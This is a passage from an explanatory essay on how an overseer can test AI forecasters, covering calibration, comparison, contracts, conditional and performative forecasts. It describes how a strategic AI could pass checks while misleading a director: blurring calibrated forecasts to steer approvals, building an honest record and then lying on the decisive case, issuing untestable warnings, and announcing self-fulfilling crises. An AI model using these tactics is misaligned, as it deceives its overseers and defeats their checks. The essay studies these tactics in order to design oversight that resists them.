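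The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. Hart shows that *N*³ days are enough to reduce the expected gap to 1/*N*, which means 1,000 days for a gap of 10 percentage points and 8,000 for 5. After 64 forecasts, the guarantee only limits the expected gap to 25 points, so an ignorant AI could hardly rely on it when forecasting a hospital's projects. The AI would pass more easily by giving the base rate every time.

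The director could make the test stricter by checking calibration separately on different sets of questions. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, show that this may achieve little. If the weather keeps repeating two dry days and then two wet ones, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated on all days, on odd days and on even days. Yet anyone who remembered the last two days could predict the next one perfectly. A check on days that follow two dry ones would expose this forecaster. But the survey also describes a later theorem showing that a forecaster who randomises can eventually pass every check a computer program could carry out.

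Over a short record, an uninformed forecaster can get a better calibration score than an honest one. On the AI's five earlier projects, a forecaster who said 40% every time would have had no calibration error, while the AI's entire Brier score counted as calibration error, even though it was the better Brier score of the two. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), this problem affected every calibration measure then known. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) cites a case in which an honest forecaster's total error grows with the square root of the number of forecasts, while the error of a forecaster who games the measure grows far more slowly. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) constructs measures that come close to rewarding honesty by subtracting an allowance for luck before counting any error. A simpler remedy is for the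 director to use the Brier score.

### Almost any test has the same weakness

If calibration is too easy to fake, the director might look for a better test. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that this won't help for a very wide class of tests. The theorem, as later papers restate it, applies under four conditions:

- The test gives a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts.
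- It uses only the forecasts that the expert made and the outcomes that followed.
- It almost always passes an expert who reports the true probabilities, whatever those are.
- The expert knows the test.

An expert who knows nothing can then randomise their forecasts so that they are about as likely to pass as the true expert, whatever the outcomes. An expert who knew the true probabilities could pass by reporting them, so, again by the minimax theorem, some randomised strategy passes without that knowledge.

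A test based on a single forecast shows why the third condition has such a serious drawback. Suppose the test must pass a true expert at least 95% of the time. When the true probability is 50%, the expert says so, and the event happens half the time. The test must therefore pass a forecast of 50% whether or not the event happens. This means an ignorant forecaster can always pass by saying 50%.

Relaxing the other conditions helps little in practice. The tester can choose secretly among several tests, but an expert who knows the odds of each can treat the whole procedure as one known test. Shmaya proved in 2008 that even an infinite record doesn't help if the tester knows nothing about how the outcomes arise. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, consider outcomes whose order doesn't matter, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Knowing this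 doesn't help the tester if the record is finite. With an infinite record, it makes possible a test that an ignorant expert can't be sure of passing, but no overseer has such a record.

The director can avoid the problem more easily by giving up the third condition. She might require a Brier score below 0.20. Sandroni's theorem doesn't cover this rule, because a perfect forecaster of coin tosses scores 0.25 and would fail. She would sometimes reject an honest expert whose questions were unpredictable, but an ignorant forecaster could no longer count on passing. The threshold is hard to choose because she doesn't know the best score anyone could get on her questions. Foster and Vohra conclude in their survey that proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate one alone.

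The theorem also shows only that a winning strategy exists, and an expert may be unable to compute it. The survey describes a test by Lance Fortnow and Vohra that is quick to run, but that an ignorant expert could pass only by factoring large numbers, which is so hard that many encryption schemes rely on the difficulty. Foster and Vohra therefore advise scepticism when a forecaster passes a test that is vastly simpler than the forecaster. Their advice applies fairly well to a large AI judged by a spreadsheet of scores.

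### Calibrated forecasts that steer a decision

An AI with some real foresight can mislead without failing a calibration test. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) studies an expert who knows the true probabilities and cares what the decision-maker does. The decision-maker takes the forecasts at face value as long as they remain calibrated, and ignores them otherwise.

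In the rain example, the chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. An expert who announces these figures is calibrated. So is one who says 60% on two thirds of the 80% days and one third of the 20% days, and 40% on the rest. An expert who exaggerates to 100% and 0% fails the test. Jain and Perchet prove that if the process generating the events is stable over time, a calibrated expert can, in the long run, merge true probabilities into vaguer ones with the same average, but can't make them sharper.

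Vaguer forecasts can be enough to change what an overseer does. Suppose half of the projects that come to the director have an 80% chance of success and the other half 30%. She approves a project if its chance is at least 50%. The AI can tell the two kinds apart, but it wants every project to go ahead, so it says 55% each time. Since 55% of all projects succeed, it is perfectly calibrated. For 100 projects, the expected results are:

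| | Honest forecasts | 55% every time |
|---|---|---|
| Projects approved | 50 | 100 |
| Approved projects that succeed | 40 | 55 |
| Approved projects that fail | 10 | 45 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.2475 |

The honest score is the average of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.3 × 0.7, and the blurred score is 0.55 × 0.45. A threshold of 50% implies that a failure is as bad for the director as a success is good. Honest forecasts would therefore give her 30 net successes, while the blurred ones would give her 10, the same as approving everything without consulting an AI.

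The director can't detect this from the AI's record alone. A score of 0.2475 might be the best anyone could do on difficult questions. Forecasting the base rate for every project also scores 0.2475, so the AI has added nothing, but she still can't tell whether it is ignorant or holding back. To find out, she needs another forecaster who can distinguish between the projects. If that forecaster gave the honest figures, it would beat the AI by 0.0625, and she would need about 93 independent projects to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference.

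An AI can beat the base rate and still influence the director's decisions by making only some of its forecasts less precise. Suppose there are 200 such projects, 100 good and 100 bad, and the AI's goal is to get as many rejected as possible. It can group 66 of the good projects with all 100 bad ones and give every project in the group the same chance of just under 50%, which is accurate on average. It gives the other 34 good projects their true 80%. The director then rejects 166 projects instead of 100. The AI's Brier score is about 0.235, slightly better than the base rate's, so it appears to have some skill.

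Calibration does limit the harm. Jain and Perchet show that someone who acts on calibrated forecasts will, in the long run, do at least as well as with any single fixed choice, such as approving everything or rejecting everything. But the director could have made a fixed choice without the AI. The better informed the AI is, the more it can steer her, because an uninformed AI can be calibrated but can't sort the projects and choose which ones to blur.

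A forecaster can have a commercial motive for blurring its forecasts. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that knows whether the chance of a good market is 5% or 95%. Precise forecasts improve its reputation, but vague ones keep users on the platform longer while they look for more information. For some values of these two benefits, its best policy is to announce only 15% or 85%. It announces 15% when the chance is 5% and 85% when the chance is 95%, but swaps the two announcements a ninth of the time. Both numbers are calibrated, so users who check them will find no fault.

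A real test also has to tolerate some error, because even honest forecasts never match the frequencies exactly. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, work out how a forecaster would use that tolerance. If every project had a 48% chance of success and the director accepted an average gap of two points, the AI could say 50% each time and get them all approved. In their main case, a self-interested forecaster does best by overstating high probabilities, understating low ones, and staying exactly calibrated in between.

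Foster and Hart describe a correction that replaces each forecast with how often events happened when the forecaster gave that number before. This can repair exaggeration, but it can't separate events that the AI has given the same forecast. If the AI says 55% about everything and about 55% of the events happen, the corrected forecasts will also be about 55%.

The director can make blurring harder by keeping her threshold secret. If she requires 60%, an AI that says 55% every time gets no projects approved, while honest forecasts would get half of them approved. Secrecy works only until the AI can infer the threshold from her past decisions.

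### Asking about things that did not happen

Sandroni's theorem covers tests that use only the forecasts an expert actually made. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) avoids the theorem by requiring the expert to supply a complete theory in advance, which gives a probability for the next event after every possible history. For ten projects in a row, each with two possible outcomes, that means 1,023 forecasts, while an ordinary log would contain only ten.

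For each theory, the tester marks out a set of possible futures that has almost zero probability under that theory, and rejects the theory if one of them occurs. A true theory will therefore almost never fail. Though improbable, the marked futures are spread so widely that some lie close to every possible sequence of outcomes. No matter how an ignorant expert randomizes among theories, there are futures in which practically all of those theories fail.

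This protection is weaker than the name suggests. Olszewski and Sandroni claim only that no strategy guarantees an ignorant expert a pass, not that such an expert is likely to fail. They also don't claim that a theory that passes must be close to the truth, and they don't recommend using the test. The original version needs an infinite record, but they also give one that can reject a theory in finite time.

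Asking about other histories may still be useful with an AI, which can easily answer 1,023 questions where a human expert would give up. The director could freeze one version of the AI and ask what it would forecast for the wards' training if the supplier delivered late, and if the supplier delivered on time. The AI would then be committed to both forecasts before it or the director knew whether the delivery would be late.

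### Comparing two experts

Comparison works better than testing an expert alone. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, rate two forecasters by the probability that each gave to everything that happened. If these probabilities are *f* and *g*, the first forecaster's rating is

$$\frac{f}{f+g}$$

They prove that essentially no other method meets three reasonable requirements, including that it treat the forecasters alike. The method uses the same ratio that favoured the AI over the director by about 200 to 1 when eight of ten projects failed, and would rate the AI at 0.995. When the two forecasters disagree enough, it reaches the right answer within a limited number of forecasts.

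An AI can have a rating of 0.995 and still forecast badly. Kavaler and Smorodinsky imagine that a fair coin decides whether it rains. One forecaster always gives a 60% chance of rain and the other always gives 10%. Both are wrong, but if it rains on five of the first ten days, the method favours the first by about 135 to 1.

Cross-calibration, a method by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart that the same paper describes, is particularly good at exposing blurring. It checks how often events happen for each combination of the two experts' forecasts. If the AI forecasts 55% for every project and a second forecaster gives each one either 80% or 30%, the director can look only at the projects the second forecaster put at 30%. About 30% of these will succeed, so the AI's 55% is wrong for them. A second forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass this check, whatever the AI does.

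These guarantees hold only if at least one expert knows something. Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, cite a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that two ignorant experts can both pass a comparative test without coordinating. The first expert must also not know the second's method. Otherwise, as Foster and Vohra's survey points out, the comparison becomes one more test the first expert knows in advance. Two AIs built on the same model offer little protection, because each can predict the other's forecasts.

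### Contracts that only experts would accept

The director could replace the test with terms that only a real expert would accept. With an AI, she would have to offer them to the company that sells it, because a fine has little effect on a model unless someone has trained it to avoid losing money.

Barreras and Riascos propose paying an expert according to how much it beats a rival's Brier penalty, plus a small bonus. Suppose the bonus is 0.05, and a seller with no knowledge thinks that a project's chance of success could be either 80% or 30%. Its safest forecast is 55%. If the rival knows the truth, the seller's expected penalty is 0.0625 worse than the rival's, so it loses 0.0125 on average even with the bonus. A seller who knows the truth and reports it can never expect to do worse than the rival, so it expects to gain at least the bonus. (The paper's own formula would set the bonus at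 0.125 here, which is too high, because a seller who knew nothing could then say 55% and still profit.)

The contract deters only sellers who fear the worst. A more optimistic seller might accept it and hope that the rival is no better. The contract also fails when both experts give identical forecasts, as two companies reselling the same model would, because each then collects the bonus without earning it.

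*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) shows that, without a rival, a contract cannot separate experts from charlatans if they differ only in what they already know, because any contract that every expert would accept is also acceptable to every charlatan. The result changes if experts are people who can find things out.

Their contract pays the expert a fixed sum to name the outcome it thinks less likely, and charges a larger penalty if that outcome occurs. In a hospital version of their example, a project is either sound, with a 75% chance of success, or flawed, with a 25% chance. An expert can run a check that correctly identifies the kind of project three times out of four. The director pays $350 and sets the penalty at $800. A charlatan who thinks both kinds equally likely will pay the penalty half the time and lose $50 on average. An expert who runs the check will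 pay it three times in eight and gain $50 on average, before the cost of the check.

This description of expertise suits current AI forecasters, whose advantage seems to be mostly research. But the contract deters only charlatans who are unsure whether the project will succeed. One who is convinced, rightly or wrongly, that it has a 70% chance of success expects to pay $240 in penalties and will accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract that every expert would accept can deter charlatans of every belief. To set the payment and the penalty, the director also has to know roughly how much an expert's research is worth and what it costs.

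### One lie on the question that matters

None of these methods protects much against a forecaster that is honest almost all the time. Foster and Vohra's survey notes that fund managers can look good for long periods by taking positions that hide large losses in rare events. An AI could do something similar by forecasting honestly on 300 routine questions, then lying on the one that decides whether the hospital stops its records project. Saying 80% when it believed 50% would add only about 0.0003 to its expected average penalty, which no test of its overall score would detect.

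Suppose the director nevertheless checks *n* past cases and finds no lies. If the AI lied independently in a share *q* of all cases, and she would have caught every lie, the chance of finding none is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. She can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that makes this chance less than 5%. Solving for the limit gives

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

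After 100 clean cases the rate of lying is below about 3%, and after 300 it is below about 1%.

The calculation depends on how reliably the director can detect lies. A case is clean if someone has established that the AI reported what it believed, and she can't establish that from the outcome alone. She would have to compare the forecast with other evidence of what the AI believed, such as its answers to the same question when it had no apparent reason to lie. If her checks catch only half of all lies, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

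A more serious problem is that the bound applies to the decisive case only if that case looks like the others to the AI. An AI that lies only when more than $10 million is at stake will pass 300 small cases without a single lie, and then lie with certainty. The 300 clean cases would say nothing about the records project. Even if five of them had involved large sums, five honest answers would rule out only a rate of lying above about 45%. (The shortcut 3/*n* is too crude for such small numbers.)

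She can try to remove the differences the AI might notice. She could ask about ten projects at once without revealing which decision is pending, leave out the sums of money, and mix invented high-stakes cases with the routine ones. Better still, she could collect all ten forecasts before choosing which to act on. But her AI has read the project's files and presumably knows which is the largest software project in the group. If she removes enough detail to disguise the case, she may also remove what the AI needs to forecast it well.

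### From idealised experts to AI systems

The results on calibration, comparison and contracts are theorems about idealised experts who have a fixed aim and know exactly how the overseer will test them. Many of these experts have unlimited computing power, and Jain and Perchet's informed expert also knows the true probabilities and forecasts forever. A language model may have no settled aim, and its forecasts can mislead simply because it is badly informed. The theorems establish what a passed test can't rule out, but not how often real systems exploit that limitation.

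Experiments by Schoenegger and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues show that AI models will mislead people when instructed to. Neither study tested whether a model would choose on its own to build an honest record so that it could sway a later decision.

Suspicious patterns in a record are hard to interpret. Feng and Tang point out that neural networks often give probabilities that are too extreme at both ends of the scale, much as their self-interested forecaster would. But those networks learned to do this in ordinary training, where they had no overseer to influence. The AI's written reasoning may not resolve this either, since the models Li and colleagues tested hardly ever mentioned the later knowledge they seemed to be using.

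The motive may also belong to a company rather than to its model. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, 2025) gives an efficient method for training a predictor on past data so that it serves the interests of whoever issues the predictions, while the predictions remain unbiased for each action they lead people to take. A seller who earned a commission on every project that went ahead could use this method even if the AI had no intentions. The director can learn how the seller earns its money much more easily than she can learn the AI's goals.

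## Warnings and predictions that depend on what the overseer does

Suppose the AI tells the director that if she doesn't replace the hospitals' backup generators by March, there is an 80% chance that a ward will lose power within the year. She replaces them, and no ward loses power. The forecast applied only if she kept the old generators, so nobody can score it, and the AI's record would look the same if it had said 5% or 99%.

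If an AI warns that disaster will follow unless the overseer takes some action, the warning is never tested as long as the overseer complies. The AI can give false warnings of this kind and still be honest in every forecast that will be checked, so a log of scored forecasts won't reveal the problem.

### How heeded warnings come to look like successes

Suppose the director heeds 20 such warnings in a row and none of the disasters happens. This is only weak evidence that the AI saved her 20 times, though she may feel that it did. If every danger was real and every precaution worked perfectly, she was certain to see no disasters. If the warnings were empty and each disaster had a 2% chance whatever she did, the probability of seeing none was 0.98²⁰, or 67%. Her record therefore favours the first explanation over the second by only 1.5 to 1.

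A quiet record can even be slightly better evidence that the warnings were empty than that they were real. Precautions are rarely perfect, and if each one left a 5% risk, real dangers would have produced a quiet record only 36% of the time.

She would learn much more from ignoring one warning. If she had kept the generators and a ward had lost power, that would have favoured the AI by 80/2, or 40 to 1. If no ward had lost power, that would have counted against the AI by 98/20, or about 5 to 1. But the warnings she ignores are not a fair sample, because she will mostly ignore those she already finds implausible.

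Careless record-keeping can also make good warnings look like failures. If the log contains only "a ward will lose power this year, 80%" and no ward loses power, the AI gets a penalty of 0.64, even though its warning may have prevented a power cut. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an AI about future risks want predictions that lead someone to prevent the predicted event.

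Sometimes no single forecast can be right, because officials respond to it in ways that change the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about COVID-19. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%. Distancing always works, and without it there are always many cases. A forecast above 50% is then followed by few cases, and a forecast of 50% or less by many. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving a separate forecast for each action, predicting many cases if officials do nothing and few if they impose distancing, and both forecasts are correct whatever the officials decide.

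The director should likewise ask for two forecasts, such as an 80% chance of a power cut if she keeps the generators and 3% if she replaces them. Only the forecast for the option she chooses can be scored. If she replaces the generators, that is the 3% forecast, although the 80% forecast persuaded her. Boeken and colleagues also show that the method is guaranteed to work only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action it is conditional on. If engineers read the warning and start checking the old generators every night, the 80% forecast may be wrong even if she keeps them.

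She can still test the unresolved forecast for consistency. If the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that she will keep the generators, its overall forecast of a power cut should be 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 3%, or about 11%. An answer of 30% would show that at least one of its numbers is wrong, but an AI that exaggerates consistently would still pass. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested models on events constructed from stock returns, using bets against their forecasts that would guarantee a profit. It found substantial inconsistency, which irrelevant details in the question could make ten times worse.

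### Conditional and causal forecasts

A correct forecast of what will happen if the director acts may not show what her action would change. A conditional forecast, written P(*Y* | *X*), gives the probability of an outcome *Y* in the cases where she takes an action *X*. A causal forecast, written P(*Y* | do(*X*)), gives the probability of *Y* if somebody made her take that action, whatever her reasons. The two differ when something else influences both the action and the outcome.

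Suppose the director is deciding whether to stop the records project and wants to know how stopping it would affect the chance of overspending next year. The software supplier is equally likely to be financially sound or in trouble. If it is in trouble, she will hear about it before she decides, and will be more likely to stop the project.

| Supplier | Chance that she stops | Overspending if she stops | Overspending if she continues |
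|---|---|---|---|
| In trouble | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Sound | 20% | 20% | 30% |

Stopping lowers the risk of overspending by 10 points in both rows. But if she stops, the supplier is probably in trouble, so the conditional forecasts are

$$P(\text{overspend} \mid \text{stop}) = 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 60\%$$

$$P(\text{overspend} \mid \text{continue}) = 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 40\%$$

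An AI that gave these figures would be perfectly calibrated, but a director who read them as the effects of her choice would continue the project to avoid overspending. The causal forecasts, which weight each row equally, are a 45% chance of overspending if she stops and a 55% chance if she continues.

The same mistake can arise whenever people choose policies by betting on their results. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such a system, called futarchy. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight objects that a conditional price shows what to expect if we learn that a policy was adopted, not what the policy would cause. Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices conditional on random decisions avoid the problem.

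The director has an easier remedy if she knows what will sway her. She can tell the AI about the supplier before she asks, and it will give her the figures from the correct row. If she doesn't yet know, she can ask about each case separately and combine the answers. Alexander suggests that an AI could do this with many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask a person about, but an AI would need only some extra computing. At least one company tries something similar, though no studies show how well it works. The method fails if the AI leaves out a variable that matters or holds fixed something that the decision would change, such as how many staff leave after the project stops.

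### How well AIs answer these questions

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found around the end of 2025 that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the idea of a conditional question. In November 2026, experts he spoke to thought that AIs were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and would not guess how AIs compared with an average smart person. The institute is preparing a better test.

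Causal forecasts are harder to score because we can observe only one course of events in the real world. The institute gets around this by using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, in which a researcher can load a saved game, change one thing and play on. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked them to forecast later turns. They then changed a civilisation's government, or gave it 500 gold, and scored the models' revised forecasts against what happened in the altered game. On average, each of the nine models forecast the altered game more accurately after taking the change into account.

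Knowing about the change did not make the models good forecasters of its consequences. In one small test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 with no condition and 0.165 with a meaningless one. When the condition was the change of government, it scored 0.360, worse than answering 50% to every question. Lee and colleagues describe these trials as demonstrations, too small to establish how well the models forecast.

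A larger study with the same game found that models get the size of effects badly wrong. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, saved games from 475 simulated worlds and made eleven kinds of change, such as adding money or altering a civilisation's attitude to its neighbours. They compared each altered game with an unaltered rerun. Their main measure is

$$1 - \frac{\text{total error in the predicted effects}}{\text{total size of the real effects}}$$

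A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. If a change adds 4 cities and the model predicts 10, the score is 1 − 6/4, or −0.5.

In the main setting, most of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but all of them scored below zero on size, which is worse than if they had predicted that the changes did nothing. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60. Sol's score rose to +0.13 when Li and colleagues gave it tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, so part of the problem was lack of knowledge. Because results varied by chance between reruns, even an ideal forecaster would have scored only about 0.39.

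The models also changed their forecasts about as much after a trivial change as after a real one. The director can run the same test by asking how the chance of failure would change if she repainted the project office. If the AI's forecast moves by 15 points in response, she should give little weight to a 20-point move for the option it recommends.

An AI that makes good ordinary forecasts may still make poor causal ones. GLM-5.3 ranked first of the eleven models at predicting quantities in unaltered games, but eighth at predicting the direction of effects. Freeciv is a simplified world whose computer-controlled players follow fixed rules, so these results may not hold in hospitals. They do show that an AI's rank on a public leaderboard is weak support for a claim of the form "if you do this, that will follow".

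### Choosing at random

A forecaster who influences a decision can profit from misleading the person who makes it. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) imagine a company that is choosing between solar and wind energy and pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. That forecast gives solar a 67% chance of profit and wind 40%. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 33% chance. If the expert says so, the company invests in wind and the expert earns nothing, because the improved solar forecast is never tested. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert is paid for correcting the solar forecast.

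An ordinary Brier score creates the same incentive. Suppose the director will pick whichever of two trainers for a ward has the better forecast of finishing on time. The AI believes the old trainer has a 10% chance of doing so and the new one has a 50% chance. If it reports this, she picks the new trainer, and the AI's expected penalty is 0.25. If it instead says the new trainer has no chance, she keeps the old one, whose lateness is easier to predict, and the AI's expected penalty falls to 0.09.

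Chen, Kash and colleagues show how to remove the temptation in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. The decision-maker sometimes chooses at random, with known probabilities, and divides each score by the probability of the action she took. The table gives the AI's expected penalty if the director follows the forecasts 90% of the time and picks the other trainer 10% of the time.

| Director's method | Honest forecasts | "The new trainer has no chance" |
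|---|---|---|
| Always follows the forecasts | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Follows them 90% of the time | 0.234 | 0.131 |
| Follows them 90% of the time and divides by the probability | 0.34 | 0.59 |

Random choice alone isn't enough, because the AI's expected penalty is still lower if she mostly picks the trainer whose results are easier to predict. Dividing each penalty by the probability of the pick removes this advantage. A trainer she picks 10% of the time counts ten times as much when picked, so on average both forecasts count fully. Honest forecasts have an expected penalty of 0.25 for the new trainer and 0.09 for the old one, or 0.34 in total. If the AI lies and forecasts 0% for the new trainer, that forecast is completely wrong half the time, so its expected penalty rises to 0.50 and the total to 0.59.

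The same weights can turn conditional frequencies into causal ones. Suppose the director faced 100 projects like the one in the supplier example and used dice to stop 80% of those with troubled suppliers and 20% of those with sound ones, or 40 troubled projects and 10 sound ones. Each stopped project is weighted by 1 divided by its probability of being stopped. Troubled projects get a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and sound ones get 1/0.2, or 5, so each group counts as 50. The weighted rate of overspending is then 45%, the correct causal figure, instead of 60%.

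Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can guarantee strict incentives for honesty in such a market unless every action has some chance of being chosen. As that chance shrinks, the possible payments grow without limit. The largest penalty is 10 if the director picks the less promising trainer one time in ten, but 1,000 if she does so one time in a thousand, and hardly any seller would accept that contract. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes a decision-maker would otherwise accept. Skipping a planned change usually does much less harm than making an unwanted one, and an overseer has to skip the change anyway to score a warning.

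The proof also assumes that the experts don't care which action the overseer chooses. An AI that wants the project stopped for some other reason may accept the worse score.

Randomizing the decision is unacceptably dangerous when the stakes are grave. Suppose the AI tells a hospital director that unless she shuts down an old boiler tonight, there is an 80% chance it will explode and kill 50 patients. To keep the warning scorable, she would have to leave the boiler running with a probability of, say, 5%. If the warning is right, two patients would die on average as a result. She would still shut the boiler down 95% of the time, and then she couldn't learn from the lack of an explosion whether the warning was right. She also can't just pretend to randomize. If the AI expects her to override the random choice when lives are at stake, it will treat the chance of an ignored warning as zero, and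 scoring will no longer give it an incentive to warn accurately.

The director could ask for a recommendation instead of forecasts. Chen and colleagues showed in 2014 that an expert will recommend the option the decision-maker prefers if the expert's reward depends in the right way on how well things turn out for her. If the AI's seller earned a fixed sum whenever the training finished on time, it would recommend the new trainer, because that would give it a 50% chance of being paid instead of 10%. The director wouldn't need to roll dice, but she would get no probabilities to check and would again have to assume that the seller has no other stake in her choice.

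### Testing on small decisions

The director can ignore some warnings if the stakes are low. Suppose the AI issues 400 warnings a year, each giving an office laptop a 70% chance of failing within three months unless she replaces it. She leaves 40 of the laptops, chosen at random, in use and replaces the rest. If about 28 of the 40 fail, the warnings are roughly calibrated, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 84%. If only 12 fail, the AI has been overstating the risk, which she could not have learned from the laptops she replaced.

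She should not tell staff which laptops are in the test, since they might treat those more gently. She should also count only the warnings she ignored because of the dice roll. If she includes warnings she ignored because she doubted them, the sample is no longer random.

Good results on laptops are only modest evidence about the records project. Projects of this size fail less often than laptops, and for reasons more particular to each one. Stopping the project would also affect the supplier, the staff and every other project that depends on them, while replacing one laptop doesn't affect the others. A strategic AI could also be honest about laptops and lie about the project, since it can easily tell them apart. The test is more relevant when its decisions resemble the important one, so the director should use the largest decisions she can get wrong without serious harm, such as whether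 to delay one clinic's move to the new system by a month.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also change the outcome directly, without any action by the overseer. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of the chance of a bank run, in which customers rush to withdraw their money. If the forecast is 10%, most customers stay calm and the chance of a run really is 10%, but a forecast of 97% causes a panic that raises the chance to 97%. Both forecasts are self-consistent, meaning they remain correct after people read them.

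The Brier score does not treat them equally. A correct forecast of *p* has an expected penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), so

$$0.10 \times 0.90 = 0.09 \qquad\qquad 0.97 \times 0.03 = 0.029$$

An AI that optimizes only for its score will announce that a bank run is coming. It can do this without having a bank run as a goal or saying anything false. Its record will then include a confident, accurate forecast of a crisis that few others predicted.

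The example adapts one by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) in which the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Their paper, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, also proves that the forecast with the best expected score is usually not self-consistent. Suppose the records project has a 30% chance of failing if nobody hears a forecast. If staff hear one, some look for other jobs, and each percentage point in the forecast adds half a point to the real chance of failure. The only self-consistent forecast is 60%, since 30 + 60/2 = 60, and it has an expected penalty of 0.24. If the AI instead announces that failure is certain, the real chance rises to 80% but the expected penalty falls to 0.20, so the AI gets a better score by exaggerating.

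Real people may not respond so predictably. Players in Naito and Shirado's repeated game drifted towards the choice the supposed AI had predicted, but people can also resist a prediction. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024), an AI predicted what share of a sum of money each participant would give to a stranger. Seeing the prediction did not significantly move participants outside the predicted range overall, but those who especially dislike threats to their freedom gave less, which took them outside it. An overseer who wants to correct a forecast for its effect on people's behaviour may not even know which way to adjust it.

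Oesterheld and colleagues looked for better scoring rules. For yes-or-no questions with a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome, they can design a rule under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to self-consistent as they like. But such a rule penalises errors very unevenly. An error near 67% might matter enormously and the same error near 50% hardly at all, so an AI trained on the rule could become bad at forecasting even odds. The rule also still favours either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast. An overseer could choose a version that favours 10% over 97% for the bank, but only if she knows beforehand which answer is better for the world. For questions with three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to self-consistent.

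*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs simple rules that discourage manipulation on yes-or-no questions, in a model that includes audits of the forecaster.

Changing how the AI learns may work better than changing the rule. In one method that Oesterheld and colleagues discuss, training moves each forecast towards what happened after the last one, without rewarding the AI for influencing that outcome. In the project example, a first forecast of 30% leads to a 45% failure rate, a forecast of 45% leads to 52.5%, and the forecasts settle at 60%. The AI has no incentive to push them further. With the bank, however, training ends at either 10% or 97% depending on the starting point, so the AI may still forecast a crisis without aiming for one. An overseer who buys forecasts from a company also has to rely on the company's account of how it trained the AI.

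### Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a design, the counterfactual oracle, to remove the AI's reason to influence anyone. A random device occasionally hides the AI's answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores the hidden answer against the outcome. When people do read the answer, the AI gets no reward, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

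The drawback is that people usually do read the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company might make a profit of 6 if the forecast stayed hidden, but 7.8 if investors saw a forecast of 6. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its forecasts were hidden, but remained wrong when investors saw them. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because whoever asks the question intends to read the answer. In the records project, the oracle's answer would be 30%, but the real chance would be 45% once staff had heard it.

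This objection is weaker for warnings. Someone who asks what will go wrong wants to know what will happen if nobody acts on the answer, and will be glad if acting on it makes it false. Unlike a log of heeded warnings, the hidden answers also provide a random sample of warnings that nobody could act on.

The same feature makes the design risky when the stakes are high. If the device hides one answer in 100, one warning in 100 reaches nobody, and it might be the one about the boiler. If the director tried to get around this by asking a second AI the same question, the first could anticipate that and would no longer be predicting a world without forecasts. The design is also limited to questions that a machine can score without help, and the AI must not be able to tamper with that machine. To find out whether a new treatment works, the hospital would have to try it even when the answer was hidden.

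Heitzig proposes taking away the AI's choice between self-consistent answers by making it report a range of probabilities calculated by a fixed rule. For simple questions, and under a mild assumption about how people react, the range runs from the probability if nobody hears an answer to the self-consistent forecast that repeated correction would reach. For the records project, this would be 30% to 60%. For the bank, if the chance of a run without any forecast is 10%, the rule gives just 10% and leaves out the possible panic. A variant that includes every self-consistent forecast would give 10% to 97%, which is honest but of little use to a customer. Ordinary scoring rules also don't work well for ranges, so the overseer would find it harder to keep a track record.

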